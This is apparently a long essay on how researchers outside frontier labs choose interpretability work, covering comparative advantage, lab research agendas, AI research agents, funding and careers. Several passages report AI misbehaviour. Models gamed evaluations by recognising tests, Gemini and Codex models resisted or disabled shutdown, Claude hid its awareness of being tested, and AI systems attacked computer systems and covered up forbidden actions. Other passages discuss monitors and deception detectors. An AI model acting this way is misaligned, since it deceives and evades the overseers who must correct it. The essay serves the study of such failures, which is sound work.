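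Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published some of the most detailed advice in September 2025. He tells newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that they can start longer projects, deciding every week or two whether to continue. He thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn on one's own because experiments need little computing power and give quick results. He recommends topics such as models that reason before they answer, AI agents that do interpretability work, and "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a hidden goal or another known flaw. He advises against working on small improvements to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

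Nanda calls his opinion of the field incredibly biased, acknowledges that many of his links lead to his own work, and invites readers to apply to his MATS stream. Following his advice also makes readers better candidates for labs like his. He is more credible when he writes against these interests, as when he criticises a line of SAE papers he helped to write and tells people who care about safety that other areas seem more neglected than interpretability.

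### The comparative-advantage argument

A common argument about what outsiders should study borrows the economic idea of comparative advantage:

1. Frontier labs have closed models, far more computing power, and data on how people use their products.
2. Researchers should spend their effort where others cannot or will not.
3. Outside researchers should therefore prefer questions that open models can answer.

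The argument can hold even if labs are better at everything. Suppose a lab team could finish eight studies a year of either kind in the table, while an outside team could finish either one study on monitoring a closed product or four on open models.

| Team | Monitoring studies in a full year | Open-model studies in a full year |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | 8 | 8 |
| Outside | 1 | 4 |

If both teams divide their time equally between the two kinds of study, together they finish 4.5 monitoring studies and 6 open-model studies. If the outside team does only open-model studies, the lab can do all 4.5 monitoring studies and still have time for 3.5 open-model studies, which raises the open-model total from 6 to 7.5. The total rises because a monitoring study takes the outside team as long as four open-model studies, but takes the lab only as long as one.

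In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Lewis Smith, Neel Nanda and six co-authors list access to frontier models, their training data and plenty of computing power as advantages of working at Google DeepMind. They consider these advantages when choosing projects, and prefer ones they can do better than people outside.

The advice to work where others do not is less reliable. A topic may be neglected because it is unimportant, and the example above assumes every study is worth the same. It also assumes the lab does the work it is best at and publishes the results. If the lab keeps its monitoring results secret, outsiders may have good reason to do monitoring studies even at four times the cost.

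The conclusion also requires that researchers can learn what they want to know by studying open models. That is a reasonable assumption if they are asking how language models generally learn to copy text, but much less reasonable if they are asking why Claude misbehaved on a particular day.

Smith and colleagues also use "comparative advantage" to mean what interpretability researchers do better than other safety researchers, such as changing a model's activations, investigating one behaviour in depth, and finding things nobody thought to look for. None of these skills requires a job at a lab, so an outsider might have the right skills for a problem but still be badly placed to work on it from outside a lab.

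### Where outsiders have an advantage

The argument works best against outsiders trying to monitor a deployed product. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's measured rate of misalignment on the company's existing tests fell to 0%. As Smith and colleagues recount, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction v for evaluation awareness, and subtracted it from the activations h:

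h′ = h − αv

Here α sets the strength of the change. With the direction partly suppressed, the model showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Nobody outside Anthropic could have done this experiment, because it required changing the activations of an unreleased closed model.

Outsiders could still test the method. The direction might also contain something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting the direction would cause the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Smith and colleagues doubt this happened but think it is important to rule out. In an open model organism, a researcher knows which flaw is there and can check whether the method reveals that flaw or creates a new one.

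Some investigations of closed models need no access to their internals. DeepMind's team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When the prompt stated that shutdown took priority over the maths, the model always complied. Anyone who could see the reasoning and write prompts could have found this. The research organisation Palisade then found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. DeepMind's researchers could not investigate this properly because Codex belongs to another company and is closed to them, as it is to other outsiders.

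Outsiders have no disadvantage in access when they study the theory of small networks, and a student can repeat the modular addition experiment in minutes, but the work may not matter. Smith and colleagues leave toy models and GPT-2 small out of the settings they recommend because a researcher can too easily end up studying quirks that do not carry over to frontier models. They accept that some such projects are excellent, but want a more convincing reason for doing them. Labs may leave this work to others partly because of these doubts, so its neglect does not show that the doubts are wrong. Smith and colleagues do suggest that people who expect future AI to be very different from today's models study topics that have stayed relevant across designs, such as superposition, which researchers can study in very small networks.

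Outsiders and labs are more evenly matched in studying how abilities form during training. Labs have the data and checkpoints for their own models, and they want to use them. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists the need to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment among Anthropic's reasons for doing interpretability. Outsiders can't assume that labs will neglect this subject, but they can study it in models with a public training history, such as Pythia and OLMo, where anyone can check the result. These models suit questions about training in general, such as whether a circuit forms before the ability it supports appears, but not questions about the methods a company uses to train its latest model, which outsiders may not know.

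The case for outside work is strongest for checking labs' claims, since the checks often need few resources and labs have less reason to look for flaws in their own work. Nanda thinks it is completely reasonable to set out to replicate a paper or show that it is wrong. He is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is substantially false.

A lab's releases determine what outsiders can check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced an Anthropic method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a written description and another tries to rebuild the vector from that description. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction accurate. The team used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases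 where the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output.

Outsiders cannot repeat that audit, but they can download the training code and trained autoencoders for several open models. They could use these to measure a weakness in the method. The first model might describe things it inferred that the activation does not contain. A team could run the method on an ordinary open model and on a copy with a known hidden goal, and count how often it reports such a goal in each. A high count for the ordinary model would be a reason to doubt similar descriptions of Claude.

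### The pragmatic turn

Smith and colleagues explain that Google DeepMind's team has given up trying to reverse engineer networks completely. The team now works on problems it thinks matter to whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level, goes well. It measures progress with a "proxy task", a test it can run today that stands in for the real goal. Members try simple methods first, such as prompting, probing and reading a model's written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only when these fail. They give a new direction about two weeks to show promise.

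They explicitly ask academics to join them. In a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) made the case with the Claude Sonnet example, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Sparse autoencoders did not beat it, despite the effort researchers had spent on them.

The team also concluded from its SAE work that it needed proxy tasks. For much of 2024, it had tried to make SAEs reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. In hindsight, it could not tell what a smaller reconstruction error meant for anything it wanted to do. It learned more from the disappointing results of its SAE probes.

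How much of this advice applies to outside researchers depends on their goals and expectations. Smith and colleagues assume that the reader's priority is AGI safety and that work should pay off within about ten years. They think AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that they favour work that would help in that period. A linguist who wants to know how networks represent grammar shares neither assumption. The team thinks such a researcher has less need for a plan to influence AGI, but should still test ideas against objective tasks.

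The team believes its advice applies broadly and deliberately left out most of the differences between labs and outsiders. Simple methods usually need less computing power, so the team expects them to help outsiders even more. But it also wants people to study modern models that reason at length or act as agents, and those cost more to run than GPT-2. As a compromise, Nanda suggests Qwen3, which comes in many sizes and can answer with or without written reasoning. He advises against mixture-of-experts models where possible, because they are large and need more GPUs.

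The team, which Google employs, denies that it turned to practical work to justify its budget and says it has a lot of freedom. It also names people outside the companies who had argued for a similar approach, including Stephen Casper of MIT and Jacob Steinhardt. Their earlier arguments are better evidence than the team's denial, because these people did not need to prove themselves useful to Google.

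### Whether measures crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 post on a personal blog, argues that the pragmatic approach combines two ways of judging research that do not fit together. One is whether researchers learned something true about how a model works, and the other is whether they improved a number, such as the rate at which a monitor catches deception. Working with activations takes extra effort, but under the pragmatic approach the result has to compete with simpler methods that don't use them. A project that taught researchers something but lost the comparison would then end, and over time only the number would count.

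The blogger's example is Anthropic's natural language autoencoder. Researchers cannot trace which part of an activation led to which part of the description, so the method gives no mechanistic explanation. If it also describes thoughts the model did not have, it may fail as a monitor too. The example supports the criticism about explanation better than the one about monitoring, because a monitor can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked their audit findings with other methods, and on a test where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the autoencoder beat the alternatives.

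Smith and colleagues anticipated part of the objection, arguing that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one study, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers, who did not know the goal, to find it. Even a single prediction can serve as a test. For example, if one direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make the model comply, and a researcher can check whether it does.

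This reply is convincing for claims that lead to a clear prediction within a few weeks, but less so for slower work. A researcher may need a year to find the right way to describe a network before there is anything to predict, yet the team advises extending an exploration without a proxy task only once. The team admits that the most important discoveries might come from undirected research and that its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. It wants the field to be more pragmatic than it is now, and it expects basic science to be overrepresented because many researchers enjoy it most.

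A commenter on the post objected to the whole way of thinking, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both offered only examples or general impressions, so the exchange does not settle how outside researchers should divide their time.

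Lindsey's practice falls between these positions. According to Smith and colleagues, his team usually starts with an interesting question or odd behaviour and tries many methods until it understands what is happening. The team finds objective tasks useful for checking the answer at the end, but is wary of focusing on them earlier. Smith and colleagues think this works for an unusually successful team, but do not expect most readers to manage it.

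### The wider agenda and Anthropic's shorter one

A researcher who disagrees with the pragmatic approach can find many other problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It covers ways to improve the methods, ways to apply them to scientific and practical goals, and the social and political questions the research raises. The two corresponding authors, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, were at Apollo Research, but the full group came from many institutions, so the list is less likely to reflect one employer's interests. It is also less useful for choosing a problem, because a large group can more easily agree that a problem is open than agree on which should come first.

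Nanda, Conmy and Chughtai signed both this document and the pragmatic agenda, so the two are not independent sources. All three presumably thought in January 2025 that a wide range of problems deserved attention, but by that December they were recommending a narrower approach. Smith and colleagues say ambitious reverse engineering should continue as one bet among several.

A member of OpenAI's interpretability team disagreed with them and soon published a personal defence of the ambitious approach, giving debugging models as a central reason to pursue it. At least one reader was glad that people at the two companies were trying complementary approaches.

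Anthropic moved closer to DeepMind's position over the following year. Lindsey says its interpretability team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing down their reasoning. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If people can no longer catch problems by reading what a model writes, they will need to inspect its activations.

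Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Finding out why often requires knowing what the model represented internally when it acted. In its working monitors, Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not think these tools are reliable enough to be the main defence.

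Lindsey describes Anthropic's plans and does not tell outsiders to follow them. The comparative-advantage argument implies that many outsiders should do something different. An academic with a secure post can work on a question for five years, which a team aiming for results within 18 months would find hard to justify. Students and fellows on short contracts have less freedom to do this. Anthropic still does basic science, so outsiders cannot assume that it is leaving every long-term question to them.

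### Whether outsiders follow the labs

SAEs are the best-known case of many researchers choosing the same topic at once. Outside researchers published the method for language models first, but the largest surge of papers, including some from the labs, came after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. Smith and colleagues had hoped that SAEs would make almost any activation interpretable, but later concluded that the technique was useful and that the field had invested too much in it. One commenter on their post, a long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability, blamed the dominance of Chris Olah's approach on a culture of "genius worship" around him.

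That is one explanation, but outsiders also had ordinary reasons to use SAEs. The early results were promising, and Google DeepMind gave away hundreds of trained SAEs, which spared outsiders the expense of training their own. A student who had never heard of Olah might still have chosen the topic. Natural language autoencoders released for open models could attract projects in the same way.

A shared mistake can also look like independent agreement. If Cammarata is right that researchers misread the early evidence about neurons, many people chose SAEs after each looking at the same misleading examples.

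Nanda's advice suggests how a mentor's interests can shape what newcomers study. He tells beginners not to worry at first about "research taste", the ability to tell which problems are promising, because it takes a long time to develop. They can take a problem from a mentor or extend an existing paper. This is sensible for learning, but a beginner who follows it will work on whatever the mentor or recently published researchers consider important. When the mentor works at a lab, the lab has influenced the topic even if it made no request. Nanda also often sees newcomers take up topics that he thinks experienced researchers should have abandoned, which suggests that some newcomers follow older papers rather than the labs' current priorities.

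Projects since 2025 have gone in different directions. Nanda now accepts fellows' projects that do not look inside a model, in line with his team's new approach. But Anthropic published fellows' work on a new kind of SAE in June 2026, more than a year after DeepMind's team made SAEs a lower priority. In November, Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons can help auditors find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. They also found that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it. Their topic fits Anthropic's interest in safety uses, and their turn to neurons fits what Cammarata, outside the frontier labs, had argued the month before. Fellowship projects usually take months, so theirs had probably started before his essay appeared.

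People also carry ideas in both directions between labs and outside groups. Subhash Kantamneni led the test at MIT in which SAE probes failed to improve on ordinary ones. By May 2026 he was at Anthropic, where he was one of three lead authors on the natural language autoencoder paper. An outsider who later works on that method will be following a lab, but also a researcher who became known for testing a popular technique from outside.

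To separate following from agreement, researchers would need to know when and why people chose their topics. Publication dates are a poor guide, because a paper from early 2026 may have begun before DeepMind's team announced its change. Dated project proposals would be better. One could classify proposals from before and after December 2025 and calculate

effect = (change in lab-mentored projects) − (change in other outside projects).

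Suppose the share of projects about SAEs fell from 40% to 15% under lab mentors and from 40% to 30% elsewhere. The drop would be 15 percentage points larger under lab mentors, which would suggest that mentors had some influence beyond that of any evidence everyone had seen. This estimate would be too low if people without lab mentors had also followed the announcement, and it could be too high if fellows who already agreed with the announcement had chosen lab mentors.

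The SAE results of 2025 are poor evidence on whether researchers agree about what to study or are deferring to labs. MIT, Stanford and Google DeepMind all released negative findings in the first three months of the year, so someone who stopped working on SAEs that summer could have been responding to any of them. It would be more informative to have researchers read the same project proposals, some with a lab's name attached at random, and say which they would most like to work on. If the name made a large difference, at least some of the apparent agreement would be deference.

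### AI research agents

Outside researchers can now delegate much of an experiment to AI agents. In September 2025, Nanda wrote that his MATS fellows of six months before had been strikingly better than those of a year before, and he credited better language models for a good part of the improvement. One fellow had taken a day to build a working agent that compared two models. These are one mentor's impressions of fellows he selected, but they suggest that writing code was already becoming less of an obstacle for small teams.

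Labs can use agents too, including on open models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic work on ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Under the comparative-advantage argument, small open models are what outsiders should study. But if a lab can cheaply assign agents to such projects, it no longer has to choose between them and its own products, and outsiders can rely less on labs leaving this work to them.

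The result applies to failures that someone had already identified and found a way to measure, so an agent could try many methods and keep the one with the best score. Choosing what to work on is a different task. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave language models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have been barely better than guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test that November, two newer models scored near 50% and a third scored below that.

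The experts' labels are opinions about proposals rather than records of which projects succeeded, so a model that disagreed with them might sometimes have been right. Still, a beginner who lacks research taste cannot safely rely on an agent for it, and a mentor's judgement remains valuable even if agents write all the code.

Agents also make it more important to choose the right measure. Smith and colleagues warn that a lie detector that only detects when a model openly writes that it should lie could do very well on a test and still miss real strategic deception. An agent that keeps whichever method scores highest could easily choose such a detector. An outside researcher could find the fault by testing the detector on an open model organism that lies without mentioning it. An agent could run that experiment once somebody had thought of it.

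## Grant and employment records: what keeps the work going

Many outside researchers depend on grants for their income. Grant records show who pays and how much, but they rarely separate interpretability from the rest of AI safety. Surveys and personal accounts are better evidence of what happens to researchers when their funding ends.

### Public money

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for NDIF, the service that lets researchers experiment on large open models. NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University. The grant runs from May 2024 to April 2028, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. NSF pays in instalments, and had committed $1.6 million at the start and $6.2 million by August 2025. The grant also covers a training programme, which Northeastern planned with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

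Unless NSF renews the grant, NDIF will need other money after April 2028. Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, asked the US government for sustained funding for NDIF and for computers reserved for interpretability. They pointed out that researchers studying how reasoning models work were using the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 because OpenAI gave no access to the internals of its own. David Bau directs NDIF and Tom McGrath co-founded Goodfire, so both would benefit directly. Their point about R1 is easy to check, but their prediction that the companies that make AI understandable will dominate the industry rests mostly on analogies with biochemistry and the early internet.

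NSF also runs a newer programme with DARPA, the US military's research agency. NSF's *AI Forge* describes it as support for university-led research on interpretability, control and robustness for national security, with companies helping to choose and manage the projects. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide from Manifund, a platform where donors fund public proposals, puts the awards at about $1.5 million for one year. That is a lot for a university group, but a PhD student needs funding for several years.

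The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project. In February 2026 it had £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each, according to the press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also backers, so the money is only partly public. My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project* lists interpretability as one of many priorities, along with cryptography and cognitive science.

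The press release promised a second round that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Charities and companies

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organization committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which includes training newcomers. It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

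Its known grants to academic interpretability groups are much smaller. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* records a grant of $743,500 in April 2025 for work led by Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench. Open Philanthropy's *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* describes a two-year grant of $737,000 for a group led by Atticus Geiger. The grant also pays for open course materials and a mentorship programme.

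A small first grant can lead to a very large one. Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how networks develop during training, started with $143,000 in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. This example comes from Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, a fundraising appeal that deliberately picks successes, so it does not show how often small grants lead to large ones.

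Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, opened a call for interpretability research in 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million for projects of one to three years on detecting or reducing deceptive behaviour in language models, so a study of grammar in those models would not have qualified. The foundation wanted tools that beat baselines that had no access to the model's weights, and it excluded work on new ways to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) unless the researchers tested them on monitoring or steering.

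For years, individuals with small projects could apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which supported Neuronpedia and some of the work on group operations. EA Funds, its parent organisation, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 on average. The fund gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025, and its managers closed it in August 2026.

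*Closing the LTFF* gives several reasons for the fund's closure. The managers considered their other work more valuable, and other funders had started similar programmes. Grants to individuals created more legal work and risk than grants to organisations. The successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and still accepts individuals.

Other funders make small grants too. BlueDot Impact, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants for AI safety and biosecurity by November 2026, averaging about $7,200 each. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* counts 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 people whom Manifund trusts to give money away on their own judgement. Demand still exceeds supply. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announced a $1 million round because its organisers thought funders lacked the staff and speed to handle small projects. Reviewers endorsed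 91 of the 581 applications, but the round funded 33, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from it.

Companies often give computing power or fellowships instead of unrestricted money. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning models. Its suggested topics include the causes of emergent misalignment. Credits suit a student who already has a stipend, but they don't cover living expenses.

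| Source of money | Size | Duration | Main recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grant for NDIF | $9 million | 4 years | One university |
| AI Forge | About $1.5 million | 1 year | US universities |
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | Varies | Researchers in 8 countries |
| Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years | Universities, non-profits and individuals |
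| Long-Term Future Fund, now closed | About $42,000 on average | Varied | Individuals and new projects |
| Thinking Machines | Up to $50,000 in credits | Not stated | Safety researchers using open models |

### How concentrated the money is

Manifund's bulletin estimates what each of the main AI safety funders gave in 2025 and will give in 2026. One way to measure concentration is to work out how many equally large funders would produce it:

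N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the funders' shares of the total. N is 1 if one funder gives everything and 4 if four funders give equal amounts.

| | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |
| Second largest share | Longview Philanthropy, 11% | OpenAI Foundation, 13% |
| Equivalent number of equal funders, N | 1.8 | 3.0 |

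Funders other than Coefficient Giving gave a total of $157 million in 2025. Even if they had doubled their spending, they could not have made up for Coefficient Giving halving its own. The field should be less dependent on Coefficient Giving in 2026 if newer funders spend what they plan to. One of them, the OpenAI Foundation, had still not published a list of its AI safety grants in November, and it has no way for researchers to apply.

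These figures are rough. The bulletin counts some money twice, such as grants BlueDot makes with funding from Coefficient Giving. It also treats funds that share donors as independent. For example, Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that another large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended in its main 2026 round.

Manifund also runs Trace, a database of more than 4,500 grants from over 700 funders, where users can look up individual recipients. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* shows that this training organisation for journalists has 11 funders but got 89% of its $26 million from Coefficient Giving. An organisation with many funders can still depend on one, and it would be worth checking each interpretability non-profit for this.

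Trace is less suitable for measuring interpretability as a whole. AI assigned most of its topic labels, and Manifund warns that these labels may be wrong. Trace's totals for funders that do not report their grants are guesses. NSF is not among its listed sources, so it probably omits NDIF's main grant. Coefficient Giving's public grant list, which is one of its sources, omits the $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for the non-profit Redwood Research.

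University salaries and PhD stipends are a more serious omission. A linguist who studies BERT on a university salary may never take money from any of these funders. The 72% therefore describes charitable funding for AI safety, and the share for outside interpretability research could be much lower. Estimating that share would require relabeling the grants by hand and adding public research grants and the salaries of the academics involved.

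### Where fellows go next

A fellowship often ends before its fellows have a permanent job. Of the 647 fellows in the profiles described earlier, 72 (11.1%) later took another fellowship. The figure was 6.9% for MATS and 20.2% for ERA, a fellowship that also covers AI governance. The true rates are probably higher, because some of the people profiled were still in their first fellowship.

The person who collected the profiles thought so many repeat fellowships were inefficient. One reader compared them to students doing several internships before graduating, and another wondered how many fellows came back mainly for the money. The profiles don't show who is right, because they list what people did but not what other options they had. The fellowships would look like useful training if most repeat fellows had turned down a research job, but like a substitute for jobs that don't exist if most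 had no other offer.

A quick analysis of the same profiles suggested that about 80% of alumni still worked in AI safety, most of them at non-profits. This is some evidence against the idea that frontier labs hire nearly everyone. But the analysis relied on AI tools and subjective judgement, and many of the fellowships train people for policy work, which labs do less of.

MATS's 2024 survey found that 49% of respondents were working or interning on alignment and 29% were researching it independently. It does not show how many worked at frontier labs, because alumni on the labs' safety teams generally chose the same answer as those at non-profits. The 1.4% who said they worked on making AI more capable are not a count of lab employees either.

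A smaller follow-up in late 2024 covered the 36 people who had finished MATS's four-month extension that July, of whom 18 answered. Six were doing independent research, four were doing PhDs and three had no job. One person had co-founded Decode Research, the non-profit behind Neuronpedia. Most participants had wanted to work at a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did so. One person did join a lab, but in a job outside safety. Because only half the participants answered and labs have grown a great deal since, this is weak evidence about fellows in 2026.

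### Whether lab hiring harms outside research

Many people who did well-known work outside the labs later joined one. Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum went to Google DeepMind after the modular addition study, and Hoagy Cunningham and Subhash Kantamneni went to Anthropic after their work on SAEs. One respondent to MATS's survey was about to pause a PhD to join Anthropic, and hoped to gain experience with frontier models and build up savings.

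People who worry about this can point out that a university group loses more than one pair of hands when an experienced member leaves. It also loses a potential mentor, and newcomers can't immediately replace that. If a fraction q of a group leaves each year and newcomers take their places, people stay for an average of

1 / q years.

If 10% of a group's researchers leave each year and are replaced, the average stay is ten years. If 30% leave, it is a little over three years, which is shorter than many PhDs. The group's size is the same in both cases, so a count of researchers would not show the loss of experience.

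Some of these people kept helping outside researchers after they moved to labs. Nanda has supervised most of his MATS fellows since joining Google DeepMind, and Lieberum led the paper on Gemma Scope, which many outside researchers use. The chance of a lab job may also attract people to the field, and if labs hire only a few of those who train for one, the rest may strengthen outside groups. People also leave labs, as McGrath left Google DeepMind and Nanda left Anthropic.

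Both effects are real, but these famous cases cannot show which is larger. Nanda is an unusually active mentor, and a researcher who joined a lab and stopped supervising outsiders would be much less visible. A lab can also decide that its researchers should spend their mentoring time on other work.

A fairer test would pair each researcher who joined a lab with a similar one who stayed outside, then count the outside projects each supervised in the two years before the move and the two years after. It would also have to count software maintenance, since a useful tool may lead to more outside research than several papers.

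Funders also lose staff to the AI industry. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. By November, Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced the winners of its interpretability call, although decisions were due that summer. His departure may not have caused the delay.

### What happens to a tool when its author leaves

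TransformerLens is a widely used tool that has outlasted its author's involvement. Nanda released it in 2022 as an independent researcher and joined Google DeepMind the following year. Joseph Bloom took over maintenance, followed by Bryce Meyer. Because the code was public, each new maintainer could build on the earlier work.

Each new type of model needed its own conversion, so the work was never finished. Maintainers had to answer questions and fix bugs too, which rarely leads to a paper. By early 2024 Bloom was also helping to set Neuronpedia's direction, and Lin credits him with turning it from a game into a research platform.

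The public record of bug reports could show whether users suffered during the handovers, which the list of maintainers does not show. One could compare how long reports waited for a first reply, and how soon the library supported new models, in the six months before and after each change of maintainer. If the waits grew longer each time, it might be worth paying for the old and new maintainers to overlap.

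Neuronpedia's problem was instead that too much work depended on its small team. To add AxBench, for example, the team had to build a way to explore its concepts and check with the researchers that everything worked. Lin gives this lack of engineering time as a main reason for making the code public in March 2025. Researchers could then write the technical parts for their own projects, while Neuronpedia's developers helped with the interface and with serving many users.

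The team paused work on most new features for two months to clean up and document the code. Lin still expected to do most of the work on collaborations in the near term, and thought poor documentation was the biggest risk. He also hoped AI coding agents would make it easier for outsiders to add features. Because the code and more than four terabytes of data are public, someone else could revive the website if it ever closed, but they would have to pay for servers and find the time to run them.

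Lin thanks the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund for their support. The Long-Term Future Fund has since closed. A tool with several funders is easier to maintain after losing one, but its developers have to write more applications.

### Working alone or on short grants

Independent interpretability researchers can choose their own questions, but some find the work lonely. One MATS alumnus called it "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said contacts from the programme had made a great difference. Another had spent years applying for AI safety jobs that fitted their circumstances, and found short grants too stressful to keep relying on.

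These comments come from a few people in a survey that covered all of AI safety. But 46% of respondents wanted more contact with possible collaborators, and 39% wanted job recommendations. All the respondents had been through a selective programme that introduced them to other researchers, so people who start without such a programme are probably more isolated.

Participants in the 2024 extension had similar concerns. Of the 16 who completed a survey near the end, 30% to 50% mentioned funding or stability, including the cost of computing power, and a similar share mentioned visas or location. Most of those considering independent work worried about its insecurity. At least 60% doubted that they had the technical experience employers wanted.

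Slow decisions make short grants harder to live on. The Transformative AI Fund aims to answer in six to eight weeks, but it warned on its application form in November 2026 that replies were taking longer. Someone with a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one after about four months to hear back in time, perhaps before the project had any results. EA Funds acknowledges that people who can't get money quickly may choose a PhD or a secure job instead.

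Many people also work without pay, including EleutherAI's volunteers and the organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Discord. In the 2024 survey, 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, but this is weak evidence of who can afford unpaid research, because people who needed an income could apply knowing that MATS paid ($4,800 a month in summer 2023).

### Offices, extensions, PhDs and engineers

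A shared office is the most direct remedy for isolation. During the 2024 extension, fellows could work at LISA, an AI safety office in London, or at FAR Labs in Berkeley. Of those who signed up for London, 58% used the office regularly, 25% used it less often and 17% hardly ever did. These figures don't show whether the office improved their research. Nearly half of all participants worked remotely, mainly for visa or personal reasons, and an office doesn't help people who can't move to the city.

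Extensions give fellows time to finish. Several said the first ten weeks were only enough to get a project going, and that they produced work they could show to others during the extension. Mentors were usually less involved by then, and fellows found research managers more helpful than during the main programme, though some junior fellows were unsure what to ask a manager for. In 2024, fellows had to find their own funding for the extension, usually from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, so extensions depended on the same few funders.

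The three people without work five months later show that an extension can postpone the problem without solving it. MATS said it had partly failed to prepare them for what came next. It planned more career coaching and wanted to identify at-risk people earlier, such as those with visa problems or no backup plan.

Unlike most fellowships, a PhD offers several years of income and a supervisor. In the 2024 follow-up, getting into academia seemed easier than getting into a frontier lab, though only a handful of people had tried either. A PhD also ties the student to one university and often to the supervisor's interests. One MATS alumnus reported some friction with a supervisor after leaving temporarily for unrelated research.

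Jobs at non-profits can offer a salary without a degree programme. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. FAR.AI planned to use part of the money to enlarge its research team, though it studies many topics besides interpretability. People who prefer to stay independent can apply to BlueDot, which decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. But its average grant of $7,200 would last less than six weeks at the $1,250 a week that MATS now pays, and many of its grants are for projects or events rather than living costs.

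Staff engineers would help with maintenance more than with isolation. NSF's grant lets NDIF employ people to run a shared service instead of depending on volunteers, at least until 2028. Schmidt Sciences offered successful applicants computing power and help from professional software engineers, but no results from that offer are available yet. It would be useful to compare similar tools with and without paid maintainers by how quickly each supports new models and how many researchers still use it after its author has left.
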